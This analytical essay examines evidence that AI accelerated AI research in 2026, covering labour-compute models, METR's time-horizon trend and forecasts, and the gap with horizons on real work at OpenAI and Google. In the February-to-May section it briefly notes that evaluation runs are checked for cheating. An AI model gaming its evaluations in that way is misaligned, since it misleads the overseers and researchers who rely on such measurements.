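If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because better methods supply only part of the growth in capability (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If methods supply half of that growth and compute growth stays the same, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they supply two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Allowing for other causes, Cotra used a range of two to three times.

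Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra gave labour and compute equal weight, which means the pace of research rises with the square root of labour. Under that assumption, doubling the pace takes 4 times as much labour and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so Cotra thought that after several months of fast progress, the necessary increase in labour might be about tenfold. Anthropic employees informally reported that internal models made them about 12 times as productive.

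The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour, which Kwa's note for METR put between 12% and 35%. At 20%, research speed rises with the fifth root of labour, so doubling it takes 32 times as much labour and tripling it takes 243 times as much. Even at 35%, doubling it takes 7 times as much labour and tripling it takes 23 times as much. Either labour matters more at Anthropic than those estimates suggest, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

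Self-reports from earlier in the year were much lower. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants typically said that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and let them work three times as fast. METR thought these answers might be too high. The survey came before Anthropic's newest internal models, so it does not contradict the later figure. But a twofold gain in labour would speed up research only 1.4-fold under Cotra's assumptions.

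According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a smaller speed-up for 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

### Google's contrary finding

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, came out a month before METR's report and reached a different conclusion about Google's own research. It found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

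Both findings may be correct, since the companies use different models and have different bottlenecks. Automating parts of the work may also do little for overall progress if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. That would fit Google's results better than Anthropic's.

At the end of November, DeepMind's new head gave a different account. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (2026) reported that he credited Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors. An executive's explanation of a company's recent success is weaker evidence than the company's formal assessment, but Google's models may also have become more useful for research in the weeks between the two. Together, the three reports are evidence of a substantial speed-up at one company, but the size of the speed-up across the industry is unclear.

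### Where a shortage of compute would still bind

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the possible feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips, the gains from the whole loop must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

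METR's report made Davidson much more confident in the first stage, because a moderate rise in capability seemed to have produced a great deal of extra labour. This labour still requires chips, though. Dprkay read from an OpenAI chart that daily token spending by the heaviest users among its researchers had doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500. Over 250 working days, that is $1.9 million per researcher at public prices. Dprkay thought OpenAI could afford only a few more doublings, even if the real cost is a tenth of that.

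Compute matters most in the second stage. Davidson thought a doubling of progress without faster compute growth ruled out the most extreme view, that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless experimental compute grows with it. But compute could still become a bottleneck after a larger increase in labour, which Davidson had always considered more plausible.

Slower chip growth would bring that point closer. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. After one year, researchers have half as much experimental compute as they would have had, and after two years a quarter. If labour and compute have equal weight, AI must multiply research labour by an extra factor of two each year to keep research at its former pace. If labour's weight is 20%, the extra factor is 16. Offsetting slower growth in training runs would require further gains.

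Some methods may also work only in very large training runs. If much algorithmic progress has come from such methods, developers could not find or use the next ones without larger runs, however many AI researchers they had. Davidson treated this as an open possibility, although METR's failure to find bottlenecks is some evidence against it.

METR's report changed Davidson's view of the third stage only slightly. Reinforcement learning had produced more progress for the research effort than expected, which suggests that improvements are easier to find than Davidson had thought. If progress really has sped up, some part of the loop must be stronger, so people who doubt that AI caused the speedup have more reason to conclude that improvements are easier to find.

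Davidson thought continued acceleration was possible but far from certain, and expected fully automated research to make progress two to three times as fast even without it. In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, halving compute growth eventually halves the pace of progress, so a speed-up of that size would be enough to cancel the slowdown while the speed-up lasted.

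## Did the fast doubling end in 2026?

METR's 2026 measurements don't show task length going back to doubling every seven months, but they are too rough to rule out a smaller slowdown. By spring, the best models were almost too capable for METR's tasks to measure, before a year of slower growth could have become visible.

### February to May

The year's starting point is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On its revised tasks, METR estimated that model's horizon at 320 minutes (5.3 hours), with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

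METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Two days later Cotra, who works at METR, gave the model's horizon as about 12 hours. That is more than double the 5.3 hours estimated for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from that same 5.3 hours to 66.

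The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks left that the model could not do. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, so the top of its success curve depended on a few failures. The lengths of the long tasks were also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

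METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. The same day, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The timing suggests that Mythos scored 16 hours or more. If so, the horizon had at least tripled in five and a half months, a doubling time of 3.5 months or less.

Mythos was the last point on the original plot, according to Nguyen and Fithian. The plot already had gaps before then. METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon, and METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models. Measuring one model takes about 1,000 runs, six per task, and at least one to two weeks of work, partly because people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

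METR kept testing new models over the summer and autumn, using fewer and harder tasks. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of the model's performance on the same speedrun and information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of both evaluations before METR approved them. The judgement about Mythos 5.2 is evidence that models were still improving in September, but nobody can convert it into a doubling time.

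### The November update

METR returned to time horizons on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with some more open-ended work. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new set of tasks are mostly estimates.

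Faisal's article gives the doubling time of 3.6 months but not which models METR included in the fit. If the fit covers several years, the average can hide a change in 2026. The table uses METR's January doubling times as the pace up to the end of 2025 and shows how fast the horizon must have grown from January to 20 November 2026 for the whole period to average 3.6 months.

| First models in the fit | Doubling time to the end of 2025 | Doubling time needed in 2026 |
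|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 0.8 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.4 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 7.5 months |
| 2026 | not used | 3.6 months |

A doubling time of 0.8 months is implausible, so the fit almost certainly does not go back to 2019. If it starts in 2023, growth sped up sharply in 2026. If it starts in 2024, growth fell back to about the old seven-month pace, in line with the forecasts of a slowdown. The calculation is rough, because it averages between two endpoints instead of fitting a line and mixes METR's old and new tasks. It still shows that the 3.6-month figure is not enough to determine what happened in 2026 unless it comes mostly from models released that year.

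Comparing individual models answers the question more directly. GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026, ten months after Opus 4.5. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 7.5-fold in that time, doubling every 3.4 months. The next table compares the year's results with the two paces, each projected from Opus 4.5.

| Date | Measured 50% horizon | Expected at 4 months | Expected at 7 months |
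|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 5.3 hours (Opus 4.5) | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| February 2026 | about 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | 8 hours | 7 hours |
| May 2026 | probably 16 hours or more (Mythos Preview) | 14 hours | 9 hours |
| September 2026 | about 40 hours, new tasks (GPT-6 Astra) | 30 hours | 14 hours |

All three results from 2026 lie above both lines. The last one, GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, is the most informative because the lines are furthest apart by then, but it comes from a different set of tasks. For it to fit a seven-month doubling time, the new tasks would have to produce horizons 2.8 times as long as the old tasks would for the same model. METR thinks the choice of tasks often shifts horizons by a factor of two in either direction, so a factor of 2.8 is possible but would be unusually large. For a five-month doubling time, the factor would only have to be 1.9, which is within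 the normal range.

Measured task length therefore most likely doubled every three to five months in 2026. METR also estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, which is further evidence against a slowdown, though the estimate uses a different index and covers only one company.

### How the forecasts did

On 14 January, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that the best at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Horizons would have had to double about every 8.3 months to reach 15 hours by the end of December, every 5.8 months to reach 24 hours, and every 4.4 months to reach 40 hours. Two weeks later, METR's revision suggested that the normal pace was already one to which Cotra had given less than a one-in-five chance.

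GPT-6 Astra reached a task length of about 40 hours with more than three months of the year left. That is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, and later models may already have exceeded it.

Cotra gave up on the January forecast in March, ten months before it was due, because it no longer seemed plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours on tasks like METR's. To grow from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of the year, task length would have to double every 3.5 months. A model on that path would have been at about 50 hours in September, so GPT-6 Astra was slightly behind, but the gap was smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

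Ryan Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast of a doubling about every 170 days now looks too slow. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the revised tasks, it implies about 18 hours in September 2026. Forecasts that reasoning training would reach its compute ceiling are harder to judge. The most specific one predicted that the doubling time would not fully return to seven months until 2027, so fast doubling in 2026 weakens that forecast but does not refute it.

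### How visible would a slowdown be?

A year after Opus 4.5, the horizon would be about 43 hours with a four-month doubling time and about 17 hours with a seven-month one, a 2.4-fold difference. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end, so a single measurement that imprecise could easily fit both. The two projections would take almost three years to differ by that factor.

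A partial slowdown is even harder to detect. With the six-month doubling time estimated for reasoning training at its compute ceiling, the horizon would reach 21 hours after a year. If the doubling time lengthened steadily from four months to seven over the year, the horizon would reach 25 hours. A constant four-month doubling time would give 43 hours, which is 1.7 times as long, but the choice of tasks alone can shift a horizon by a factor of two.

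ErnestScribbler confirmed that errors common to all models barely affect the doubling time. But the extra uncertainty about Opus 4.6 arose because there were too few tasks it could not do. That problem affects only the strongest models, so it does not cancel out when METR compares them with older ones.

The old tasks would also run out during 2026, the year in question. The best horizon passes METR's 16-hour limit in early June at the four-month pace, and in late October at the seven-month pace. Anyone using those tasks could therefore have noticed that models were reaching the limit early, but could not have measured how fast they improved afterwards.

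Longer tasks only partly solve this. Cotra doubts that a time horizon of several weeks means the same thing as a horizon of one hour. Debugging a failing test is hard to divide among several people, while most month-long projects already consist of pieces that different people can work on at once. If nearly all long projects can be divided like this, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and its measured horizon might rise sharply without much change in ability. Cotra expected dividing projects to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team, rather than one person, would need.

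### Reliability

A slowdown might also appear first at higher success rates. In August 2025, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier, had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon had grown by half, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 6 months, and the 80% horizon by a quarter, which corresponds to about 11 months. One could read this as a burst of progress that ended with o3, after which the 80% horizon grew slowly again.

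Two models released so close together are weak evidence for that reading, and the long-run data do not support it. METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% success rates as very similar, and expects the same at higher rates. It does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 50% and 80% horizons can still grow at different rates for a while if the success curve changes shape. In METR's formula, the 50% horizon is $4^{1/\beta}$ times the 80% horizon, where $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. The ratio is 5.7 at $\beta$ = 0.8 and 10 at $\beta$ = 0.6. If $\beta$ fell from 0.8 to 0.6 over a year in which the 50% horizon doubled every four months, the 50% horizon would grow 8-fold, but the 80% horizon would grow only 4.5-fold, doubling every 5.5 months. Models would be improving faster at sometimes completing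 long tasks than at reliably completing medium ones.

Lapses on easy tasks also flatten the curve, which may explain some of the fast growth at 50%. But when METR counted Opus 4.6's lapses as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell by only 0.4 of a doubling, or less than two months of progress at the four-month pace.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's tasks have checkable answers, which suits reasoning training, so the trend might have stayed fast while becoming less representative of other work. METR's November update included tasks meant to test this. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than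 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The weakness is clear, but it does not show that progress has stopped. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The improvement is noticeable, but the scale is too coarse to give a growth rate, and there are very few such tasks. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

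Earlier METR studies found a similar gap. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. But METR also found exponential growth in several other fields, starting from different levels, so a shorter time horizon on messy work does not by itself mean a longer doubling time.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

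The day after METR's update, the author and investor Ramez Naam challenged the trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Naam compared it with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use among their own staff, and estimated an 80% horizon on real work of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data for the same models were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

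Naam estimated the METR side of this comparison by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours. For OpenAI this gives $33 \times 16$ minutes, or 8.8 hours at 80% success. Horizons at 50% are usually four to six times longer, which implies a 50% horizon of 35 to 53 hours, close to the working week that METR reported for GPT-6 Astra. Naam's larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, are less certain. They compare real work with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which would mean a 50% horizon of roughly 110 to 160 hours.

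In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), describes where agents' performance remains uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

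The 46% figure provides a rough check on Naam's 16 minutes. If METR's success curve also describes OpenAI's tasks, and 2.8 hours is the typical length in the two-to-four-hour group, then a curve that passes through 80% at 16 minutes and 46% at 2.8 hours has a steepness of about 0.65 and reaches 50% at 2.2 hours. Naam's number is therefore compatible with OpenAI's, but the choice of success rate makes the gap look larger. At 50%, METR's working week is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, instead of 33 times. Naam calculated the 9 minutes for Google from the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

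An 18-fold gap is still large, and OpenAI reported that its models do less well on work from its employees than on METR's original tasks. But the two horizons measure different things. METR's human times come from people new to the project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as those who know the code. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on how long its own experienced staff take, that alone could explain most of the gap.

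METR also removes tasks that prove confusing or faulty, while employees sometimes give an agent a job that is impossible or badly described. This difference matters especially at 80%. If a tenth of the jobs are impossible, the agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve above, this cuts the 80% horizon to just over a third of its length. If a fifth are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length, so it has no 80% horizon. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum, along with the suggestions that the Epoch index may be a poor measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

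A constant gap, however large, would not change the doubling time. But Naam claims that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, and Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, task length grows only 2.2-fold in four months. Even if the real-work horizon had not grown at all, the gap could have tripled only against a forecast that rises faster than METR's measured trend, as the one in the scenario *AI 2027* does. The tripling therefore depends at least as much on the forecast as on OpenAI's agents.

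People also give agents different work as the agents improve. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents were succeeding more often. If people give better agents harder jobs of the same length, the horizon on those jobs will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Over the four months Naam examined, a four-month doubling time would have doubled the horizon, while a seven-month one would have raised it by about half. A modest shift in the mix of tasks could hide or create a difference of that size.
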